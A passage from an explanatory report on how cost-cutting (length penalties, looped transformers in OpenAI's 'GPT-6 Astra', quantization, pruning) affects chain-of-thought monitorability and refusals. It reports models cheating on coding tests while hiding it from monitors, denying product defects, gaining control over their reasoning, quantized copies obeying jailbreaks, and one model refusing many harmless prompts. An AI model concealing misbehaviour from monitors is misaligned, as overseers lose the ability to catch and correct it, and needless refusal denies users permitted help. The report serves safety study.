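That is arguably a loss of reliability more than a loss of honesty, and it may be specific to this kind of training. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on only 2,223 competition maths problems, then tested them on medicine, banking and ethics. A large developer would train on a much wider mixture. They also compared the trained models with the originals, not with models given the same maths training without pressure to shorten their reasoning, so some of the inconsistency may come from the maths training. However, ThinkPrune used the same problems and left two of the three models about as faithful as before, which suggests that the kind of length pressure matters too.

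### Does a monitor still catch bad influences?

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it with the intervention method from OpenAI's tests, in which a monitor read only the chain of thought and had to tell whether a cue had changed the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues had released scoring code and most of the data for those tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026).

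When given cues about the user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, even when its reasoning was 70% shorter. The shortest chains still began by summarising the user and relating the answer to the user's views, as in "Since Greg is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". One sentence is enough to reveal this kind of influence, so even a short chain had room for it. This result looks more encouraging than OpenAI's on Scruples, but the tests differ, and a monitor can easily find a cue that the model openly discusses.

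With the misleading medical cues, most models lost 0.1 or less, except under L1 with a 512-token budget, where all three lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. How much training had shortened a model's reasoning mattered more than the absolute length, which again didn't explain the loss. At that budget, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 against Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

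The cue's influence disappeared from the text in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue. Among responses that gave the suggested wrong answer, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40% of cases, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as support for a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. The second pattern is probably harder to deal with, because a monitor that searches for mentions of the cue will find one and still misclassify its role.

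Lewis-Lim and colleagues review earlier studies, which gave mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models evaded it by reasoning in Chinese. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a post that accompanies a technical paper, proposes a way to predict which penalties will do harm. It classes a reward on the reasoning as aligned with, orthogonal to, or in conflict with what the model needs to write to solve the task. In one toy task, the model had to keep track of a series of coin flips, and a length penalty pushed it into abbreviations so ambiguous that a reader could no longer follow the count. The penalty conflicted with the task because the model needed the information, and writing it clearly took too many words.

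That account fits the medical results reasonably well. A moderate limit removes repetition, and a severe one forces the model to choose what to leave out. None of this work covers agents, where monitoring matters most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tried to study them, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete the available test tasks reliably enough.

### Pressure on content is more dangerous

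A length penalty gives a model no particular incentive to hide anything, because it penalizes an incriminating sentence as much as an innocent one of the same length. But a model can avoid a penalty on the content of its reasoning either by behaving better or by no longer writing about what it does.

When the pressure was strong, the models in *CoT Monitoring* kept cheating but admitted to it less often. Counting only the cheating they admitted to would have made the training look successful. The researchers applied this pressure deliberately, but a developer can also apply it by mistake.

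OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The harm may depend on how strong the training pressure is, since models in the deliberate experiments hid things only after a lot of optimisation. A developer that grades the content of reasoning by mistake may not know whether it has taught the model to hide things until it investigates separately.

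This is fairly good news for a company trying to save money. Pressure to shorten the reasoning is what cuts costs, and it seems much less harmful than pressure on the reasoning's content unless the company pushes it very far. The danger is that each round of compression starts from reasoning that earlier rounds have already shortened. If monitorability depends on the total compression, several modest cuts could add up to a severe loss of monitorability without a large loss showing at any single step.

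### Can training restore what compression removes?

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers should do more than protect the chain of thought from bad incentives, and should train it directly to be informative. Rewarding the model for a monitor's approval risks teaching it to fool that monitor, so their reward doesn't involve one. It measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output that follows:

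reward = log(probability of the output after its own reasoning / average probability after all the reasoning samples for that prompt) / length of the output

Suppose the model writes four chains of thought for one question, and the first leads to a one-token answer. That answer has a probability of 80% after the first chain, and 20%, 20% and 40% after the others. The average across all four is 40%, so the first chain's reward is log(0.8/0.4), or about 0.69. If the answer were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help anyone predict the answer.

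A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code, in which harmless-looking phrases stand for particular answers. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues limit how much training can change the output that follows a given chain of thought. They also concentrate the training on the less informative chains, so that the model can't raise its average by improving chains that were already informative.

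One test of the method used GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, after its reasoning on hard science questions had been deliberately compressed. The compression cut the median length of the reasoning from 681 tokens to 230. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. Removing two-thirds of the text therefore lowered the rating by about 8%, which supports the view that moderate compression leaves most of the useful information in place. The compression harmed ability more. Accuracy on competition maths fell from 78% to 59%, a loss few companies would accept for a cheaper model.

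The monitorability training then recovered 56% of the lost rating on the science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. It recovered 42% and kept 82% on a broad knowledge test, and recovered 24% and kept about 73% on competition maths. The median chain on the science questions grew to about 311 tokens, a third longer than the compressed version but less than half the original length. Maths accuracy rose to 64%. But rewarding the model just for writing more repaired compressed reasoning about as well, so a developer with only this problem might not need the new method.

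Monitorability training did better on models that had learned to hide things. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to cheat on coding tests while keeping the cheating out of its reasoning. It cheated on 86% of problems, and a monitor caught 1.4% of those cases. After monitorability training, it cheated on 27%, and the monitor caught 37% of those cases, with few false alarms. A model rewarded only for length wrote as much as the one given monitorability training, but the monitor caught under 4% of its cheating. In a customer-support test, a model that had learned to deny product defects did so less than half as often after monitorability training, and the monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%.

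These improvements are large, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating in the coding test. The improvements also come partly from the model revealing what it is doing and partly from it switching to different behaviour. The switch is welcome, but it doesn't show that a monitor could catch a model that kept misbehaving.

Compression also made the model better at shaping its chain of thought on request, and the monitorability training didn't reverse this. Wang, Low and colleagues treat this ability, called controllability, as a warning sign, because a model that has it may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. They found that reinforcement learning can increase it. In Anwar and colleagues' tests, the original model followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 3% of the time. After compression, the figure was 6%, adjusted for shorter text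 having fewer chances to break a rule, and after the monitorability training it was 6% to 7%. These rates are still low, but OpenAI expects larger models to be harder to monitor, and *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's finding that GPT-6 Astra already is.

### What the extra training costs

Anwar and colleagues don't report their method's monetary cost or chip time, but the amount of training is modest in some cases and substantial in others. Repairing the compressed model took 500 training steps, compared with 200 to compress it. The customer-support model took 700 steps, while 100 were enough to make monitoring easier on three safety benchmarks. The method reuses the responses that reinforcement learning already generates, so it produces little extra text, but it must score every output against every chain of thought for the same prompt. Eight responses per prompt require 64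 scorings, and 16 would require 256. The researchers expect this to become a problem for agents, whose responses can run to many steps.

A developer pays for the training once per model, but any change in the length of the reasoning affects every request. On one of the safety benchmarks, the training improved monitoring and shortened the average chain from 482 tokens to 429, which made the model slightly cheaper to run. In the coding test, the average chain grew from 53 tokens to 237. With the compressed model, the developer would lose roughly a fifth of its token savings on science questions. It would also have to repeat the training if later updates undid the effect, and Anwar and colleagues haven't yet tested how well the gains persist through further training.

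## What happened when a more efficient model became harder to monitor?

A length penalty makes a model write less, but the model still needs text to work through a hard problem. A different design or a more capable model could reduce that need. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations together warned about this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which does more with fewer written tokens and is harder to monitor than the model before it.

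### A safety property nobody paid for

Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which each forward pass carries information in one direction, from the first layer to the last. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only if the model writes a token and reads it in the next pass. An 80-layer model can therefore do at most 80 layers of consecutive work before it has to write something. If a problem took 400 layers of consecutive work, the model would need at least five passes, with a token written between passes.

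Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a chain of thought is useful to a monitor. First, on hard enough tasks the model has to use the text as working memory, and people can usually understand it because the model learned to write from human text. Second, models often write out reasoning from habit, even when they could do it without writing. The second reason is less dependable because the habit can change without the model losing any ability.

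Developers got readable reasoning as a side effect of training models to reason in text, which they did because it made the models better at tasks such as maths and coding. Korbak (2025) said "We got lucky" in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Keeping the text informative did take some restraint, which OpenAI's idea of a monitorability tax partly covers. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in the essay *An Alien Mind* that the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to train the reasoning to look good. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

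A developer faces no trade-off over readability while the best available design also produces readable reasoning. If a better design produces less readable reasoning, a developer who keeps the old one gives up a saving or an improvement. The developer then has to value readability enough to accept that loss, as with any other safety measure.

Korbak and colleagues listed several ways this could happen. With more reinforcement learning, the written reasoning might drift away from ordinary English. Developers might train the reasoning directly, for instance to make it shorter, or affect it indirectly by training the answers that follow it. New designs might let models reason at length in their internal numerical values, without writing anything. They asked developers to test for monitorability, publish the results in their system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and consider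 them when deciding what to train and release. They also said that a developer that adopted a design without a monitorable chain of thought should explain the decision in the system card.

### How recurrent depth works

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Such a model runs some of its layers several times for each token. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design, but Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

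Raschka explains the method with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026. The model runs each token through its 22 layers, then feeds the result back into the first layer and runs the same 22 again before it predicts the next token. The table compares this with running the 22 layers once and with building 44 different layers. The first three columns of numbers are relative to the plain 22-layer model.

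| Design | Layer parameters to store | Computing per token | Keys and values to store | Layers of work in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 layers, run once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
| 22 layers, run twice | 1 | 2 | 2 | 44 |
| 44 different layers, run once | 2 | 2 | 2 | 44 |

Looping therefore saves memory compared with a deeper model, but it doesn't reduce computation per token. It also doubles the amount of work the model can do before it writes something, which worries people who rely on reading the chain of thought. Some of them call reasoning that stays in a model's internal values "neuralese".

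Looping can still lower the bill if the extra internal work lets the model write fewer tokens. Suppose it raises the computing per token by a share r and reduces the number of tokens by a share g. The total stays the same when

(1 + r) × (1 − g) = 1, which gives g = r / (1 + r)

If a model runs half its layers twice, r is about 50%, so it breaks even when it processes a third fewer tokens. That is about 1,430 of the 4,300 tokens in the first worked example. They would all have to come out of the 3,000 tokens of reasoning, so the looped model would save money over the same model without loops only if its readable reasoning shrank by more than about 48%.

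### Where does the figure of 50% to 90% come from?

Kahn's article in *Fortune* reports much larger savings. It says studies found that looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but it doesn't name the studies. The research Raschka reviews points to much smaller savings. The most careful comparison, a September 2026 paper called *SMELT*, gave looped and standard models about the same computing per token, the same number of parameters and the same storage for keys and values. It estimated that the looped models needed 6.8% to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

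*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post from the day after the news report, includes two other estimates. In the first, running a block of layers twice made a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters, so a looped model might match an ordinary one with 10 trillion parameters while having only 7.25 trillion, or 27.5% fewer. But if the model looped all its layers, each token would take as much computing as in an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion parameters, 45% more than in the 10-trillion-parameter one. The second comes from a reader of the post, who understood a paper on a model called Loopie to show that looping made the same amount of computing run about 30% faster by using memory better.

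*Fortune*'s figure of 50% to 90% does match the saving in stored parameters. A model that runs the same layers n times stores a fraction 1 − 1/n fewer layer parameters than a model of the same depth whose layers are all different. That is 50% fewer for two runs, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Someone probably mistook this saving in memory for a saving in computing. Without the names of the studies, this is a guess, but nothing in the research that Raschka or the LessWrong post covers shows a 50% to 90% reduction in the cost of serving a model.

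### What the tests of Astra found

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's monitorability evaluations. Monitors that could read the chain of thought detected misbehaviour less reliably in Astra than in Sol, particularly when testers had told the model to avoid detection.

Without such instructions, most of the difference came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which more often left out what a monitor needed and were more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, much of the difference disappeared, though Astra was still clearly harder to monitor in two of the tests. The difference was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. Monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, in some tests because Astra's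 answers revealed more about what had influenced them.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, gave Astra competition maths problems and allowed no written reasoning. It measured the model's no-reasoning time horizon, which is how long a person takes to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes, nearly nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be inflated because the model may have seen some of the problems or their solutions during training.

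A second group reached a similar estimate with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. But many of the tasks were too easy for Astra, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed it would fail all of them. Without that assumption, the estimate was two and a half hours. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. Before Astra, the same group had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

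The institute also found that Astra reasoned in a more compressed style than earlier models. People could generally follow it, but more of its phrases had no clear meaning, and there were early signs that its reasoning got harder to read in the later steps of a long task. Astra was also better at controlling how it wrote its reasoning. It followed instructions about this in 93% of the institute's samples, against 48% for Sol. In OpenAI's test, which used chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. Six months earlier, OpenAI's article *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had described the lack of such control as a good thing.

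The institute had little time for these tests, included no long agentic tasks, and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a task is hard enough that the model must reason in writing, its reasoning still seems to be visible.

OpenAI also argues that Astra is better aligned than Sol, so there is less misbehaviour to catch. The evidence in its *Safety overview* (2026) includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which monitors raised about half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. But a monitor that misses more misbehaviour would also raise fewer flags. If it caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and 40% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if both models misbehaved equally often. Some of the drop is probably real, because OpenAI's monitoring also checks actions.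 Still, a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour when the monitors are less reliable.

### Was it capability or architecture?

Jakub Pachocki replied to the news report within hours. He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and that monitorability was declining for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. In *An Alien Mind*, he gives three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. Second, models are better at shaping their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

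According to the system card, OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's chains of thought during training. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, as the model's ability to do without written reasoning also rose. OpenAI is still investigating why.

Raschka also doubts that looping was a major cause. More capable models have long needed fewer tokens because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to get similar results, but few people concluded that Sol was dangerously opaque. Raschka thinks Astra's performance comes mainly from better training methods and data, with looping perhaps helping a little.

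Critics of OpenAI's account point out that the change is too large to fit the existing trend. Astra reached a level in 2026 that the researchers had forecast for around 2030. A jump in general capability could still explain this, but so could a change in design.

Pachocki's figure doesn't settle this, because a factor of two in depth may matter a lot. The LessWrong post on Astra's architecture cites research in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the no-reasoning time horizon. At that rate, doubling the depth would double the horizon about 2.6 times, multiplying it by 6.2 and raising Sol's from 3.6 minutes to about 22. That would account for most of the rise to 30.9.

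This calculation probably overstates the effect. The layer result comes from open models and has several confounding factors, and a repeated layer should add less than a new one. Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol, so the increase from Sol to Astra could be small. The post also cites Joey Yudelson's rough estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to escape monitoring in a standard test. Pachocki's statement therefore rules out a model that reasons for a very long time without writing, but depth could still have contributed to Astra's results.

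In its system card, OpenAI rules out architecture as a particular cause of the rise in controllability, but not of the ability to reason without writing. Two months later, Wang, Low and colleagues linked that ability to better pretraining and to some architectural changes. Their results fit OpenAI's view that capability is a major cause, but they also make architecture harder to dismiss completely. Capability probably explains much of the decline, but nobody outside OpenAI seems able to tell how much recurrent depth contributed.

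### Did cost pressure cause it?

Kahn links recurrent depth to cost, noting that many businesses have been complaining about their AI bills. Those complaints give OpenAI a motive to cut costs, but they don't show that it chose the design for that reason. OpenAI hasn't said that it did, and the savings in the best comparison are modest.

Prices don't suggest that OpenAI was cutting costs either. At maximum effort, Astra costs about the same as Sol and scores two points higher, according to a benchmark comparison quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. But Raschka finds that Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol to reach a given level of accuracy, so a customer who was happy with Sol's results can now pay for less reasoning.

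Cost and capability are hard to separate here. A model that can do in one pass what used to take a page of reasoning is more capable and cheaper per task, and it gives a monitor less to read. OpenAI could therefore have made the model harder to monitor just by training a better one, without trying to cut costs. Customers who want to save money will also choose a lower effort setting, and Astra's chains of thought are least informative when they are short.

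A company might also prefer unreadable reasoning because, as Kahn notes, it makes a model harder to distil (competitors can't as easily train a cheaper model on its reasoning). This is probably a weak motive for OpenAI, which already hides the full reasoning from customers.

OpenAI's decisions show it was willing to make some sacrifices for monitorability. It says it limited the use of recurrent depth, and it added monitoring to Astra that takes significant computing power. So there is only weak evidence that cost pressure caused the decline in monitorability, and fairly good evidence that rising capability did. That is still a problem for the view that cost-saving safety measures last, because readable reasoning became less useful even though OpenAI wanted to keep it.

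### Will other developers go further?

The first reactions to the report were severe. Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought this might be the biggest setback for AI safety so far, if the report was accurate. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because others might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might.

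Greenblatt later asked more specific questions, including whether OpenAI keeps Astra's number of loops low for now but could easily raise it. A looped model might get deeper without the new layers and extra training that an ordinary model would need. The 2025 research model that reportedly inspired Astra's design was trained with varying numbers of loops, so that its operator could choose 8, 32 or 64 when running it. Its score on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while its maths and coding scores kept improving for longer.

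At the moment, cost discourages developers from using many loops, because every loop takes computing. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved their model slightly, but not enough to justify the expense. The largest looped model in the LessWrong post's survey of the research, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses two passes, while the much smaller 2025 model averaged 32 in training. The survey deserves some caution, because the post's author had an AI model write it and hadn't read most of the papers. It also can't show what happens in a model as large as Astra, which the author guesses uses three or four loops. If somebody makes many loops efficient, cost will become a reason to use more of them.

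Researchers also disagree about how much hidden depth is too much. Fabien Roger of Anthropic has proposed counting a model as reasoning mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 consecutive operations between readable tokens. He estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks such a limit gives little protection. The computation theorists he consulted told him that a cap on depth is useful only if it is very low.

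Efficiency methods other than looping could also remove readable reasoning. Kahn describes Prefix Sliding, which keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of the tokens in between.

### A limit without a number

OpenAI says in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it doesn't give the limit. It also doesn't promise to preserve readable reasoning itself, because monitoring could rely on activation probes or on training models to confess what they did. This is a reasonable way to define the goal, but outsiders can't use it to tell whether the next model breaks the commitment.

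The 2025 joint paper had asked for more than a general commitment. Pachocki and Greenblatt both signed it, as Constantin notes in an article on their dispute, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI followed much of the paper's advice, since the system card reports a decline that makes OpenAI's product look worse. But the only mention of architectural changes in the card's chapter on monitorability is a statement that they didn't cause the rise in controllability. The chapter doesn't describe the changes or explain why OpenAI made them.

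Proposals for a shared standard began before Astra. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, called the ability to monitor reasoning fragile in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommended that developers agree on standard tests and publish the results with each model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four measures: how natural the chain of thought's text is, how faithfully it reflects the model's reasoning, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor. The paper also asks developers to let outsiders read the reasoning. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four.

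After the Astra report, Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications. Pachocki wants to go further and make companies' voluntary safety policies mandatory, and says independent auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. Winter (2026) argued in *Suspicious Minds*, a November article in the legal publication *Lawfare*, that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability and that developers shouldn't trade scrutiny for capability.

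A company that limits its loops while others don't may lose customers to them, but a shared standard wouldn't put any company at a disadvantage. The standard would have to apply to the results of monitoring tests rather than to a particular design, because OpenAI attributes most of the decline in monitorability to capability, and a ban on loops wouldn't prevent that part of the decline. Such tests are hard to agree on. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could check.

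The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. Before Astra, Anthropic's Claude models had more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models did, and Anthropic has disclosed that it accidentally put training pressure on some of that reasoning. The training method that Anwar and colleagues presented in December might recover some of the lost monitorability, but they tested it on open models much less capable than Astra.

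## Do cheaper copies of a model keep its safety training?

A developer can also compress a finished model so that each token costs less to produce. Unlike a length penalty, compression isn't meant to change what the model writes. Companies usually check that the compressed copy is still about as capable as the original, but they often assume without testing that it still refuses the same requests.

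### How compression saves memory

Quantization stores a model's parameters at lower precision. At the usual 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, Llama 2 70B takes 140 GB. At 8 bits it takes 70 GB, and at 4 bits 35 GB. A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so the software splits the parameters into small groups and stores a scale for each group. In one common format, the scales bring the total to 4.5 bits per parameter, or about 39 GB.

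Suppose the parameters in a group range from −0.30 to 0.45. With 4 bits, there would be 16 evenly spaced values 0.05 apart, so a parameter of 0.13 would be rounded to 0.15. With 8 bits, there would be 256 values about 0.003 apart, so the rounding error would be far smaller.

Quantization reduces the bytes per parameter (p in Erdil's formula for chip time), so the chip fetches the model from memory faster. Storing the parameters in 4 bits doesn't reduce the number of calculations, so a busy service may gain little speed. In *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), GPTQ, a popular 4-bit method, cut Llama 3.1 8B from 14.96 GB to 5.40 GB and its delay from 955 to 730 milliseconds, but tokens per second hardly changed. A host still saves money if the smaller model fits on fewer or cheaper chips.

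Pruning removes parameters instead of rounding them. Setting half of them to zero saved no memory in the same tests, because the file still stored the zeros. When two of every four parameters were zero, a pattern that lets the chips skip the zeros, the model produced about 70% more tokens per second. But its score on grade-school maths fell from 77% to 4% with one pruning method, so few companies would want to use that model. Removing whole layers saves both memory and computation.

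### Why refusals can change when benchmark scores don't

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier findings that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of a reply and on a single direction in the model's internal activations. Suppose a model gives a 51% probability to opening with a refusal and 49% to opening with "Sure", and always picks the likelier opening. A small rounding error can then turn the refusal into a full answer. The same error wouldn't change the answer to a history question if the model gave the right answer a 95% probability.

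Changes that cancel out also don't show up in average scores. If 20 of 1,000 answers go from right to wrong and another 20 go from wrong to right, the score stays the same. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that a 4-bit copy of a small reward model chose differently from the original in 3.99% of choices between two answers, while accuracy differed by 0.03 percentage points.

### What happened to refusals

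*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), the first broad study, tested three models and five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness. A 4-bit model was about as trustworthy as its original, but 3-bit quantization and pruning half the parameters both reduced trustworthiness significantly.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, got much worse results at 4 bits. They measured how often two 7-billion-parameter chat models followed harmful instructions. The original Llama 2 model did so 0.3% of the time. The table gives the rates for copies made with three other methods and for copies that the researchers repaired with their own method. The three methods train the model further on sample data, which here was harmless conversations.

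| Bits per parameter | Repaired with Q-resafe | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 15.1% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 25.4% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

The copies did well on tests of general usefulness. At 8 and 4 bits, further training is a more likely cause of most of the damage to safety than rounding, because even a little of it on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. If rounding had been the main cause, the 8-bit copies should have been much safer than the 4-bit ones, but they were only slightly safer. Below 4 bits, precision clearly matters too.

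AWQ, another popular 4-bit method, involves no further training. Chen and colleagues tested it on Llama 2 under several settings for how the model picks its next token. These settings alone raised the share of harmful instructions the original model followed from its usual 0.3% to between 18% and 30%. The 4-bit copy followed 30% to 42%, so it was less safe than the original, but by much less than a comparison with 0.3% would suggest.

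The safest quantization method depends on the model. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five language experts rated answers to 1,067 questions from a Llama 3.1 8B model and its quantized copies. They found 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit method called QUIK and 13.5% for a 2-bit method. But when an AI judge rated copies of a Mistral model, QUIK was the least safe of the three 4-bit methods.

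Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for compressed copies that a company might approve by mistake. Of 45 copies of six small models, nine had quality scores that were higher than the original's or at most two points lower, but their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ. The quality scores mostly measured how closely the wording matched reference answers, which is a weak test of ability, but companies do use scores like these. Copies in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, did much better, with refusal rates changing by at most three points at 8, 6 and 5 bits.

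Kaya's results make it hard to blame 4-bit quantization itself, because its effects differed across the three models tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious, not better at recognising harm. In a separate test of how easily a model's refusals break down, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 was more likely than the original to produce harmful content. A Qwen3 copy showed no significant change in either test.

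To test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the parameters or replaced them with random noise. The resulting changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real errors up or down, the effect grew or shrank. So the original effect came from the particular pattern of rounding errors, and a different method at the same number of bits can have a different effect.

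That may explain why audits disagree even about a single model. Kadadekar found that a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 points less often than the original, while a GPTQ copy in Kaya's tests complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. The two studies used different prompts and software, so they tested different copies with different rounding errors. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's safety from the label "4-bit GPTQ".

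Pruning's effect on safety is also hard to predict. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much general ability a copy kept and how much safety it kept. One pruned Llama model kept all of its safety score but only 40% of its reasoning score. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that removing whole layers damaged refusals more consistently. The small models it tested refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before the layers were removed and 29% to 51% afterward.

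Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it may not apply to the largest ones.

### Bias and truthfulness

Quantization can change which groups a model treats unfairly without changing its overall bias score. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared 50 quantized copies with their originals on 13 sets of questions. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall score did not change significantly. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others. Answers the original was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, and 4-bit copies changed four to six times as much as 8-bit copies.

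Truthfulness held up better. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to judge simple factual statements. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97% at 16 bits, 95% to 97% at 4 bits, and 68% and 85% in two 2-bit versions. A 2-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model still scored 97%. On TruthfulQA, the truthfulness of the small model's written answers fell by less than one percentage point in the 4-bit versions.

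### What restored the refusals

Chen and colleagues repaired quantized copies by giving the original model and the copy the same prompts, then training the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own, which requires no human labels. They updated only the parameters that seemed most important for safety, scoring each one by multiplying its value by how much the training error changes when the parameter changes. Updating the top-scoring 60% reduced harmful compliance in a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 from 42.2% to 1.8% and took 1.2 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). Updating all the parameters reduced it to 1.6% and took 2.1 GPU-hours.

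Retraining can also restore unwanted refusals. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, the original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned copy on a mixture that included safety examples brought back both kinds of refusal. When the mixture left out those examples, the retrained copy refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but it also refused only 50% of unsafe ones.

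Compression methods can also protect safety. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) describes a pruning method that spares the parts of a model most involved in refusing, and reports refusal rates up to 50% higher than those of an ordinary method that uses the same amount of computing. *Q-realign* (2026) uses quantization to restore safety that a model lost during specialized training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A company that already planned to quantize the model would get this repair at almost no extra cost, which is about as close as this research comes to a negative alignment tax.

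### Does anyone test the version that customers use?

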